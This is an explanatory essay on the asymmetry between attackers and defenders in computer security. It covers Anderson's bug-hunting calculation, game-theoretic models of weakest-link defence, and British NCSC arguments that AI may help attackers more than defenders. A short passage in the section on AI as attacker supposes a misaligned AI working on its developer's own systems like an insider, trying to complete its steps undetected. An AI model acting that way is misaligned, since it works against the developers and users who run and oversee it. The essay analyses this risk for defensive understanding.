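# Attackers, defenders and the assessment of threats from advanced AI

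## What the asymmetry between attacker and defender is

In security, attackers and defenders rarely face the same task. A common maxim in computer security is that an attacker needs to find one way in, while a defender has to close every way in. Many take this to mean that attackers start with an advantage. The maxim combines several claims, and whether attackers have that advantage depends on which of them hold in a given case.

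### Origins of the maxim

The best-known expression of the asymmetry comes from a terrorist group, the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA). On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying with members of her cabinet for their party's conference. The bomb killed five people, according to The National Archives' *The Brighton bomb* (2014), but Thatcher was unhurt. In a statement reprinted in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA said it had been unlucky and added: "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always."

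The police had searched for bombs, but only on the first floor, where a handler and a dog went through Thatcher's suite and other rooms. The bomb was behind the side panel of a bath on the sixth floor.

Computer specialists had the same idea some years earlier. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer, had served on "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system with official permission to expose its weaknesses. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) described the ordinary way of securing a military computer, finding holes and patching them, as a game of wits. He called it "a rather unbalanced contest" because the designer had to find all the holes, while the enemy had to find only one that remained.

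Schell was criticising one method of defence, and thought defenders had an alternative. This was the "security kernel", a small set of programs and associated hardware that controls all access to information. Because the kernel was small, designers could check it against a mathematical model. Schell argued that a kernel that matched its model would withstand even attacks its designers had never imagined.

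Many programmers know the version in Michael Howard and David LeBlanc's manual *Writing Secure Code*, which lists four principles under the heading "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". The first, as given in the December 2002 edition's contents list on O'Reilly, is "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." The second is that defenders can guard only against attacks they know about, while attackers can look for unknown weaknesses. The third is that the defender must be constantly vigilant while the attacker can choose when to strike, and the fourth is that only the defender has to follow the rules.

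The IEEE's reviewer of *Writing Secure Code* disliked the list and cited its second principle as an example of why programmers need a basis for their designs. Schell would presumably have agreed, since the kernel's appeal was that it did not depend on knowing the attacks in advance.

### Three claims in one

**Coverage asymmetry** is the maxim's literal claim that the attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the defender must deal with all of them. A family leaving on holiday has to lock the front door, the back door, the garage and the bathroom window, because a burglar can get in through any one left unlocked.

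**Focus asymmetry** means that attack is the attacker's whole job, while security is one of the defender's many concerns. A shopkeeper has to watch for thieves while serving customers, ordering stock and doing the accounts, whereas a shoplifter can concentrate on stealing. Schell saw that most computer professionals knew no way to break into the systems they used, because they wanted to get on with their work, but even junior ones succeeded once someone assigned them to try. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University adds in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that defenders often need approval to buy a tool, hire someone or wipe a compromised machine, while most attackers have fewer people to ask.

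**Error-cost asymmetry** means that a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a mistaken defensive action can itself cause an outage or a loss. A thief trying a list of stolen card numbers loses only a few seconds each time one is refused, but a bank that refuses a genuine card can leave a customer unable to pay for a hotel room. Lohn's example of such a mistake is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, which crashed computers, grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other sectors.

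However, Lohn points out that a failed attempt can reveal the attacker's techniques or infrastructure and so make the next attempt harder. The IRA's statement left this out. A palm print on a hotel registration card identified the Brighton bomber, Patrick Magee. In June 1985 police arrested Magee and four others in Glasgow, before any of the bombs the group had planned for that summer went off.

These claims are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A full-time guard narrows the gap in attention but may still forget the bathroom window. A tool that found every flaw in a program would largely solve the coverage problem, but somebody would still have to install all the fixes without bringing the system down.

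### The vocabulary of an attack

One of Schell's cases shows how the basic terms relate. Multics was an operating system highly regarded for its security. When a user asked for information, Multics first checked whether the user had permission and then carried out the request. Schell's team found that a user could change the request between the two steps.

That gap was a **vulnerability**, a flaw that someone could use to break a system's security. An **exploit** is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case a way of swapping the request at the right moment. A vulnerability that attackers know of before a fix exists is a **zero-day**, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A **patch** is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only those who install it. Patches can also introduce new vulnerabilities. After Honeywell, the maker of Multics, corrected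 all the flaws the team had reported, the team broke into the new version through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

The **rediscovery rate** is the share of flaws found by one party that another party independently finds within a given time. It affects how much a patch helps the defender, because fixing a flaw that no attacker would ever have found gains little.

Getting in is seldom an attacker's final goal. An **attack chain** is the sequence of steps an intruder must complete, from first access to that goal. In its work on Multics, Schell's team got past the access check, copied a university's encrypted password list and broke the cipher. It also planted a hidden bypass in the manufacturer's master copy of the system and deleted the evidence from the audit record. The bypass took fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000, and the manufacturer could not find it even after learning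 that it existed and how it worked.

Security specialists now describe such sequences with standard lists of stages, such as Lockheed Martin's "cyber kill chain" and MITRE's ATT&CK framework. Defenders use **defence in depth**, which combines several imperfect layers of protection so that an attack must pass all of them. An intruder might have to get past a firewall to reach a machine, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and then send data out past a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour.

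### Two formulas

Suppose a system has n possible ways in, and each is open with probability p, independently of the rest. Any one of them is shut with probability 1 − p, so all of them are shut with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is open is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system has 100 ways in, and each independently has a 1% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 63%. With 300 ways in, it is 95%. To bring the chance below 10% with 100 ways in, the defender would have to cut the chance of a lapse at each one to about 0.1%. This coverage asymmetry favours attackers. The security engineer Ross Anderson used similar reasoning in a well-known calculation about bug-hunting.

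Now put the attacker inside, with k steps still to complete and a probability q of passing each one unseen. The chance of finishing unseen is

q^k

An intruder with a 90% chance of passing each step has a 35% chance of completing ten steps and a 12% chance of completing twenty. Here a single lapse can expose the intruder, so defenders have the advantage, provided that whoever notices the intruder can act in time. That advantage shrinks as intruders become more skilled. An intruder with a 99% chance of passing each step has a 90% chance of completing ten. The advantage also depends on the attack requiring many steps. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, let attackers read other users' private information from public web servers, with few further defences in the way.

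Lohn collected nine arguments from the literature on cyber conflict that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. One argument for the attackers' advantage is that they need only one success, and one for the defenders' is that attackers must penetrate all defences. Both can be true, because an attacker has to get past every layer within one campaign but may be able to run many campaigns. If each campaign has a 35% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent campaigns succeeds is 88%. The same calculation applies to repeated attempts at a catastrophe.

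The calculations above assume that the entrances are independent of one another, and likewise the steps, which is often untrue of real systems. A hundred entrances that run the same software may all be open or all be shut. In the extreme case, the chance that at least one is open falls from 63% to 1%, though if one is open, they all are. Similarly, if one monitoring system watches all ten steps, an intruder who fools it once may fool it every time, and the chance of finishing unseen rises from 35% towards 90%. Shared causes like these reduce the attacker's advantage in the first formula and the defender's in the second.

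Lohn uses a thought experiment to show how much the outcome can depend on whether attacker and defender find the same weaknesses. A strong defensive AI finds and deals with a million weaknesses or attack techniques, while a weak offensive AI finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a pool much larger than a million, the attacker will almost certainly find something the defender missed. But if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one does, the defender will have dealt with everything the attacker could use.

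### The offence-defence balance

Neither formula includes cost, which affects how hard defence is. A defender can easily check a hundred doors if each check costs a penny. The **offence-defence balance** compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack.

The idea comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states which arm for their own safety alarm their neighbours, and that this is less dangerous when defence has the advantage over attack. Critics later complained that the theory had no agreed definition of the balance between the two and no way to measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) proposed defining it as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. A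 high ratio favours the defender. Lohn notes a rule of thumb that an invading force on land needs to be three times the size of the defending one. In computer networks, the common belief is that attackers have the advantage, although scholars have reached no consensus.

The phrase has since picked up other meanings, and Lohn shows that they need not agree. It can refer to stability (how strong the temptation to attack is), expense, the extent of the damage, how far a weak state can coerce a strong one, or simply difficulty and inconvenience. The military effects of cyberattacks have been fairly muted, including in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though some people infer from the large sums spent on defence that offence has the upper hand. That spending may be part of what makes serious damage hard to cause. Even expense is difficult to measure, since estimates of what an offensive operation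 costs differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and prefers to ask whether a new technology shifts the balance towards offence or defence.

The Course Correct, a blog that discusses the balance between attack and defence in relation to AI and biotechnology, argues that there is no single balance. The ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's depends on the opponents and the goal. In its invented example, a country that wants half of a mountainous neighbour's territory must spend three times what the neighbour spends on defence, a ratio of 3:1. If it wants all the territory, the ratio drops to 1:1 because the defenders have too few people to cover the whole country. Against a more exposed country, the ratio is 1:2, so the attacker needs to spend only half as much as the defender.

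When either country might strike first, there are two ratios to consider. Suppose the first country still faces 3:1 when it attacks, but its neighbour has built its forces for attack and faces only 1:6. Multiplying the two gives 1:2, which is below one and so favours offence overall. Both countries then have a reason to attack, although one of them is well protected at home.

Computer crime is uneven in the same way. A ransomware gang (criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment) can pick the school or hospital with the worst defences. Its chances there are a poor guide to its chances against a large bank with a security team on duty all night.

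### AI as a tool and as the attacker

One role AI can play in this contest is as an attacker's tool. Harm that people do by using AI as a tool is called **misuse**. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (April 2026) that the most advanced models had shown they could discover vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors could use these to exploit systems faster and on a larger scale. When searching takes less effort, an attacker is more likely to find an unprotected vulnerability, and when campaigns take less labour, an attacker can run more of them.

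Defenders can use the same models. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists system hardening and better threat detection among the uses. In the two formulas, hardening lowers p and detection lowers q. Errors can still do damage, though. Lohn warns that a defensive AI able to shut down processes or wipe machines could do more harm than good if an attacker tricked it.

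In the remaining case, the AI system is itself the attacker. **Misaligned AI** pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it might act against the people who run it without any human directing it. Lohn observes that human insiders can do a great deal of damage with little technical skill because they already have access. A misaligned system operating on its developer's own computers would be in a similar position, so the number of ways to break in would matter less to it than the number of steps it still had to take undetected.

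## The view that attackers win because one flaw is enough

Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge gave the best-known argument that defenders cannot make up for coverage asymmetry by working harder. Governments and large companies can often put far more people into finding flaws than the criminals or spies who want to get in, but in Anderson's example the attacker wins even against a defender who searches ten thousand times as hard.

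### Anderson's calculation

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagined two men testing the same software. Paddy works for the IRA and wants the list of informers in Belfast, stored on a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to learn of each bug before Paddy does. Paddy has a day job, so he manages only 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours a year.

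The software is something like Windows 2000. Anderson supposed that it had a million bugs and that each would turn up, on average, once in a billion hours of testing. In any given hour, then, a tester has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a particular bug. The chance of hitting any of the million is

1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000

A tester finds about one bug per 1,000 hours. In a year, Paddy finds one bug and Brian finds 10,000, which is 1% of the million bugs in total. Paddy's bug could be any of them, so there is only a 1% chance that Brian has found it too.

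The paper instead prints 100,000 bugs a year for Brian and a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. This is a slip, because those results would take 100 million hours of testing a year, ten times what Anderson gave Brian. Correcting it makes Brian's position worse. Anderson wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian has found only about a tenth of the bugs after ten years, and the chance that he knows all ten of Paddy's is about one in 16 billion. He would need 69 years for an even chance of finding any particular bug.

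Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) used the example again, this time with a defender who spends a million hours. That defender has a 0.1% chance of finding the attacker's bug in time, which Anderson accurately described as "very little chance".

Fixing bugs barely slows Paddy down, either. After Brian's first year 990,000 bugs remain, so Paddy's next search takes about 1,010 hours instead of 1,000. Paddy needs 1,000 hours to find a bug, and Brian needs 693 million hours to have an even chance of finding that same bug first.

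Anderson's explanation was that "different testers find different bugs". Suppose Paddy takes one book at random from a library of a million. Brian has read 10,000 of them, but he has probably not read that one. Brady, Anderson and Ball noted in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, the paper behind the statistics, that a debugging team soon finds few new bugs. When somebody else takes over the program, they often find several important bugs quite quickly.

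### Anderson's three ways out

Anderson considered three ways a defender might escape this disadvantage. One is that most bugs are harmless. If only 1% of them affect security, Paddy needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, so he has to recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other groups. That is hard for a man with a day job, but much easier for a government. Brian's odds do not improve, though, because he still finds only 1% of the dangerous bugs each year and so has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's.

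A defender might also remove many bugs with a single fix. Anderson's example was the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it and overwrites the memory next to it. If half of the dangerous bugs were stack overflows, a new compiler (which turns source code into a program a machine can run) might remove them all. Brian would need 69 years to halve the number of bugs by finding them one at a time. But halving the number only doubles the time Paddy needs to find one. To stop Paddy, Brian would have to eliminate one class of bug after another until hardly any bugs were left.

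The remaining solution is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs, which was Schell's idea for the security kernel. Brady and colleagues worked out that when testers concentrate on one part of a uniform program, they find each bug there faster in proportion to how small the part is. Suppose the critical part is a thousandth of the code and contains a thousand bugs. If Brian spends all his time there, each bug turns up about once per million hours of testing, and he has roughly a 96% chance of finding every one within a year, which would leave none for Paddy to find, however many volunteers he has.

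Anderson doubted that anyone would build such a system soon, because it would make applications harder to write and operating system vendors wanted to attract developers. He concluded that "Attack is simply easier than defense", and compared the situation to air warfare in the 1920s and 1930s. But he did not think such advantages were permanent. The machine gun had favoured defence in the First World War, and by the Second the tank had shifted the advantage back to attack.

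### Walls with many builders

Brian is a single defender with a single budget, but the security of most real systems depends on many people. Economists had studied that problem before it came up in computing. Jack Hirshleifer told a story about Anarchia, an island where each family maintains its own section of the flood wall. As Anderson retells it in the *Economics* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020 edition), the island is only as safe as the laziest family makes it.

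Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that people leave less of the work to others under the weakest-link rule than when everyone's contributions simply add up. A family that neglects its section cannot rely on its neighbours' work, because the water comes in through the gap. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction experimentally and found strong support for it.

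Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats the security of a computer system as a good that everyone shares. Each person chooses how much effort to make, bears the burden of it, and benefits if the system works. A sensible person stops when the burden of a little more effort would outweigh the added safety. When security depends on whoever makes the least effort, nobody gains by doing more than that person, so the person with the least to gain relative to the burden sets the level for everyone. Adding more people changes nothing if they are all alike, but if they vary, a larger group is more likely to include somebody very careless or very overworked, and the system becomes less reliable as it grows.

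Testing is different because the efforts of many testers add up. Anderson and Moore concluded in *The Economics of Information Security* that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. According to Anderson's chapter, Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers by the early 2000s.

Varian also found that the builders can get stuck at a low level, or even at zero, because no family has a reason to raise its section while the next one is in ruins. He proposed a legal standard of care, under which anyone who fell short would pay for the damage. Medieval Venice gave its elected ruler near-dictatorial powers over flood defence.

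### Fighting on every front

Varian added an attacker who, unlike the sea, plans its attacks. The two sides meet at a single point, and there is a limit on how much effort each can make. The outcome depends on which side has more to gain relative to its costs. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If the attacker does, the defender has to make its maximum effort. Nothing in this contest favours attack as such. Coverage asymmetry requires more than one place to attack.

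*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Neither side has a fixed budget, but each side's effort is deducted from its payoff. A side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort made there.

Under that rule, if both sides spend the same amount on each of ten fronts, the defender has a 50% chance on each and about a 0.1% chance of holding all ten. For an even chance of holding all ten, it needs a 93% chance on each, which means outspending the attacker by 14 to 1 on every front. With 100 fronts, the required ratio rises to 144 to 1. At some point the defender would have to spend more than the prize is worth. Clark and Konrad found that when there are many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each. It then does no better than if it had given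 up at the start, which defenders in their model sometimes do.

The attacker here knows where all the fronts are, whereas Paddy did not know where the bugs were. The best way to use that knowledge depends on what decides who wins a front. Suppose each side has ten units of effort and the defender puts one on each of ten fronts. Under the lottery rule, an attacker who also spreads out evenly breaks through somewhere 99.9% of the time, while one who puts everything on a single front succeeds 91% of the time. If the larger force always wins, the attacker can break through at any front with slightly more than one unit.

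Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010) ran experiments on contests of this kind in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*. When the larger force always won, attackers struck one random target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicts. Under the lottery rule, the theory predicts that attackers will spread their forces evenly across the targets, but they still attacked a single target almost 45% of the time.

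*Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, applies similar reasoning to computer networks in the age of AI, and assumes the attacker knows even more. It assumes that surveying possible targets costs almost nothing and that AI will lower the cost further. In its example, an attacker wants a company's production data. A direct attack on the database has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting past three strong defences. Tricking a developer who keeps the company's passwords in a browser at home has a 0.045% chance of working, which is 450,000 times higher. The attacker therefore targets the developer, and any further money the company spends on defending the database is wasted.

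Under the Alliance's formula, defenders can still lower an attacker's chance of success. In the earlier system with 100 ways in, each open 1% of the time, adding a layer to each that stops nine attacks in ten cuts the attacker's overall chance from 63% to 9.5%. Closing a way in altogether also helps, which is why the Alliance puts stronger boundaries ahead of faster patching. The Alliance says these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured them in a real network.

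### What the argument needs

Anderson's result requires a very large number of flaws, all equally hard to find, which he later called an extreme case. In the model by Brady and colleagues, some bugs are much easier to find than others, and testers find the easier ones first. After t hours of testing, the next bug takes about t/k hours to find, where k depends on how good the code was to begin with.

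This is much better for Brian. If k is 10,000, Paddy needs 1,000 hours to find a bug after Brian's first year, about the same as before. He needs 2,000 hours after Brian's second year and 10,000 after the tenth, which is a decade of his spare time. With a million equally elusive bugs, ten years of Brian's work would have raised Paddy's search time only to about 1,105 hours. Brian still has to put in 10,000 hours for every hour Paddy needs.

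The argument also depends on both sides searching at random. If testers tend to find the same bugs, Brian's chance of having found Paddy's is higher than 1%, perhaps much higher. In 2020, Anderson looked back on his early models and asked whether the real world matched them, or whether related bugs and the vendor's inside knowledge skewed the results. How often people rediscover the same bug is an empirical question, and researchers disagreed about it from the start.

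Concentrating the search on particular parts of the code can also help the attacker. Free software volunteers mostly fix the faults that annoy them, and Anderson doubted that they would give the code for smartcard readers as much attention as a hostile government might. He compared the attackers to bandits who can gather to rob any bank on the frontier, while the sheriff's men have to guard every bank. But he pointed out that gathering in one place gives the bandits an advantage only if they are better than the sheriff at picking the bank. If bugs are scattered evenly through the code, no part is a better place to look than another.

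Anderson made Brian's job look easier than it would be by counting a bug as dealt with once Brian had found it. At 10,000 bugs a year, Brian would send Microsoft 27 reports a day, and Anderson joked that the company would start filtering out his messages. He also cited a study of IBM's mainframe software that found the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them.

Nobody in the example notices Paddy using his bug. How often defenders notice intruders is a separate question, but noticing would greatly change the hours each side needs. If Brian saw the theft and worked out how Paddy had done it, he could fix that one bug out of the million without spending hundreds of millions of hours looking for it. Paddy would then have to spend another 1,000 hours finding a new one. The fix would come too late to protect the informers on the stolen list.

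### When it pays to wait

Some defenders can afford to learn this way. Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled the exchange as a game of many rounds called the iterated weakest link. A defender faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. In every round the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender knows the price of each defence but, unlike the attacker, has only a rough idea of what each attack costs, and so does not know which link is weakest.

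In their worked example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after that $1,000 more. A defender who knew these costs would block the eleven cheapest attacks and suffer no attacks. The table gives the best strategy as the defender's uncertainty grows, first for a defender who must buy all defences at the start and then for one who can add them later.

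| Uncertainty about attack costs | Must buy at the start: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | Can add later: defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences at first and suffers more attacks, but wastes less money. Its return on security spending is 53%, compared with 31% for a defender who must decide everything at once. With high uncertainty, a defender who gets only one chance does best to buy nothing, because it would probably protect the wrong things. This resembles the surrender in Clark and Konrad's model, but here the defender gives up because it doesn't know what to protect. If the same defender can respond to attacks as they come,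 defending is worthwhile again.

British banks had a similar experience with payment cards. When they replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without presenting a card faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks responded by issuing devices that checked customers' PINs for online purchases. Böhme and Moore argue that a sensible security strategy can result in some breaches, though a newspaper reader might have blamed each new wave of fraud on incompetence.

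Waiting is less attractive if defences are expensive to set up and the money cannot be recovered. Böhme and Moore found that when uncertainty is moderate, such costs make it better to buy more protection at the start. Developers can also reduce the need to wait by taking more care when they write the software. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this care to the model as an investment that makes attacks more expensive and reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the flaws are.

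Böhme and Moore counted only the defender's own losses. Waiting for attacks to reveal which flaws to fix may be right for a company but harm its customers. The strategy also depends on the size of each loss. In the worked example, an attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, so the defender can take several and still come out ahead. If the first successful attack would destroy the asset, fixing the flaw afterwards would be too late.

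## The view that attackers win because attack is their only job

Coverage asymmetry would be a problem even for defenders who thought only about security, and most have many other concerns. According to the argument from focus asymmetry, these concerns put them at a disadvantage even when their systems have few flaws. Some security officials now expect AI to make the disadvantage worse.

### A maxim about politics

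Dave Chismon set out the argument in September 2026 in *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. He is the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. (An "agentic" AI system takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out itself.) Chismon began with a favourite maxim: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." He credited it to Halvar Flake, who is well known in computer security.

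Flake, whose real name is Thomas Dullien, has worked on both attack and defence. The security conference organiser Black Hat (2017) credited him with early methods of attacking Windows and of comparing a program before and after a patch, and mentioned his later work on defensive technology at Google. In *Why we are not building a defendable internet*, the abstract of a talk he gave at Black Hat, Dullien (2017) put the point more mildly, saying that "most" defensive problems are political and organisational. This milder claim is easier to accept, because designing something like Schell's security kernel is as technical a problem as any attack.

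"Political" here mostly means office politics. An attacker wants to know whether an exploit exists for a given flaw, or how to avoid detection. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), an article for small businesses, gives the NCSC's examples of what holds defenders up. Somebody has to approve the money to replace an old server, persuade the people who run a system to stop it for patching, or get permission for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. The technical answer may be obvious, but security is "a cost of doing business" for the defender, as the NCSC puts it, and competes with other costs.

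### Why AI might help attackers sooner

Chismon next argues that AI agents do well at work where they can tell whether an attempt succeeded, because they work by trying something, checking the result and trying again. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), which describes Chismon's post, explains that attackers usually find out quickly. They can see whether an exploit worked and whether malware planted on a victim's machine "calls home" to them.

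An attacking agent may learn within seconds whether an attempt has worked. Chismon wrote that defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state". If a company tightens its firewall and nobody breaks in that year, the new rule may have kept someone out, or nobody may have tried. A company that suffers a serious break-in once every five years on average has a 37% chance of going five years without one even if it changes nothing. A measure that halves the risk raises that chance to 61%, so five years without a serious break-in are only weak evidence that the measure works.

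Defenders also work on the live systems they are trying to protect, so their mistakes can disrupt the business. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN staff use to reach the company's network from outside, and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down the company's IT and a botched defence that did the same, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone." The error-cost asymmetry applies here too, since a failed attack seldom stops the attacker's own business.

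Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which limits how much an agent can speed up the work. If an agent proposes 500 changes a day and an engineer needs ten minutes to check each one, the checking takes 83 hours, which is more than ten engineers can do in an eight-hour day. Attackers don't have to wait for such checks, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He called this "an inconvenient truth".

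Attackers have less of an advantage in signals than it seems, because some defensive tasks give signals as clear as any attack does. A software company looking for flaws in its own product can tell that it has found one when an exploit works, and it can search on a test copy, where a crash harms nobody. Martin noted that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders seem to have made quick use of AI where their work resembles the attacker's. The obstacles Chismon described begin when thousands of other organisations have to install those patches.

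The lack of a visible rise in attacks is evidence against a simple reading of his argument, in which attackers should already have gained an advantage. But it doesn't refute his forecast that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation, but greater model capability doesn't show how much criminals have used it.

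### What a defender can safely automate

Chismon suggested that defenders judge each use of AI by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, rather than avoid AI altogether. Heaton summarises the safe starting point as a tool that advises a person instead of changing anything itself, works on a limited set of systems, and makes mistakes that are easy to undo.

The table applies a plain reading of the five tests to three possible jobs. Chismon recommended starting with the first job, and the other two are illustrations.

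| Test | Summarise threat reports for an analyst | Cut one office laptop off the network | Patch the VPN that all staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many systems does it affect? | None directly | One | Every remote connection |
| Impact: how bad would a mistake be? | It misleads an analyst | One person stops work | Remote staff cannot work |
| Criticality: how much depends on the system? | Little | Usually little | A great deal |
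| Predictability: can staff tell beforehand what will happen? | Mostly | Mostly | Not always |
| Reversibility: can staff undo it quickly? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, after an outage |

The answers depend on where the machine is, because disconnecting a laptop in an accounts office is a nuisance, but a patient could die if a machine monitoring them is disconnected.

Used this way, the tests keep automation away from the most important systems, which are often the ones an intruder most wants to reach. A company might let an agent isolate laptops on its own but still need someone with the right authority to shut down its main database, even at three in the morning. Chismon acknowledged that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use. In the meantime, he wrote, organisations should keep improving their security "the traditional way".

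### Who bears the loss

Economists have an explanation for why a competent organisation might leave a known weakness in place for years. The organisation that protects a system may not be the one that suffers the loss when the protection fails.

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives the example of fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. The American banks spent less on security than the European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. The European banks grew careless, until fraud became too common to ignore.

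Even when the loss falls on the right organisation, it may not fall on the right person inside it. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when one employee has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. Imagine a programmer who divides the week between new features and security. The programmer earns a bonus of b for each hour's worth of features and c for each hour's worth of security, and finds an hour of either equally tiring. Each hour moved from security to features then brings in an extra

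b − c

Since nobody can easily measure security, c is zero, and any bonus for features makes it worth moving every hour from security to features. A bigger bonus strengthens that incentive. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer might do better to give the two kinds of work to different people, or to pay a flat wage, even though hard work on the measurable task would then earn nothing extra.

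*Internet's Security Woes are Not All Technical* (Sheridan, 2017) reports that Flake described much the same thing in his 2017 talk. He said that employees add features because features bring praise and promotion, while few offer to remove code, although removing it would leave attackers less to attack. Similarly, he thought the biggest personal risk for heads of security was looking as if they had missed a threat, so they bought products that seemed a reasonable choice because, if the product failed, "at least it's not your fault."

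Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning suggests giving security to a separate team, so that some defenders have defence as their only job. But that team then has to persuade everyone else, and the people who keep the systems running get the blame if a security change breaks them. The conflict between security and other work is then between two departments instead of within one employee's schedule.

A contributor to the security mailing list Dailydave (2025) argued that the technical answers are already known and "don't stick, because of the perverse incentives". The contributor had come to favour regulation, which they considered dull and slow but able to reach everyone. This position is close to Varian's proposal of a legal standard of care, and to the American rule on disputed withdrawals, which gave banks a reason to improve without prescribing how.

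### Organisations that adopt defences late

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most discussion of AI and security focuses on the wrong defenders. Big technology companies, which they call "leading-edge organizations", have large security teams, and some look for flaws in other companies' software as well as their own. Most companies are very different. A "trailing-edge" organisation relies on old software, has too few security staff and struggles to follow even standard advice.

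The world was due to spend $213 billion on cyber defence in 2025, according to a forecast that Murphy and Stone cite, but that money is very unevenly spread. A British government survey from the same year gives an idea of how the rest manage:

| Precaution | Share of UK businesses |
|---|---|
| Policy of applying security updates within two weeks | 32% |
| Two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) | 40% |
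| Any security training for staff in the past year | 19% |

In its November 2026 announcement *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that could find and exploit their old weaknesses.

Yet neglecting security has often been reasonable. Many of these companies spend little on it until an attack succeeds and then spend a great deal, and Murphy and Stone infer that their managers expect either no attack or one that would cost little. Leaked customer data may cost the customers far more than the company, which is rarely liable for their losses. Most companies also escape notice, because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets.

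Their account of the attacker's choice amounts to an inequality. An attack is worth launching if

s × V > C + a × F

where s is the chance of success, V is what the attacker would gain, C is the cost in labour and tools, a is the chance of arrest and F is what arrest would cost the attacker.

In a hypothetical example that ignores the risk of arrest, an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing $5 million from a well-defended bank, so an attempt is worth $50,000 on average. The same attacker has a 40% chance of extracting $20,000 from a small manufacturer, so that attempt is worth $8,000. If an attack takes $10,000 of skilled labour, the bank is a target and the manufacturer is not, despite its poor defences. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the manufacturer becomes a target too, while the bank was already a target and has prepared for attacks. Cheaper attacks would therefore bring the greatest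 change to organisations that adopt defences late.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to change other terms. Agents can take over work that used to need a trained person at each step, and people with little technical knowledge can follow an AI system's instructions. Investigators often identify attackers by how they write exploits, which malware they reuse and what hours they work. An AI system can write new tools and work at any hour, which would lower the chance of arrest.

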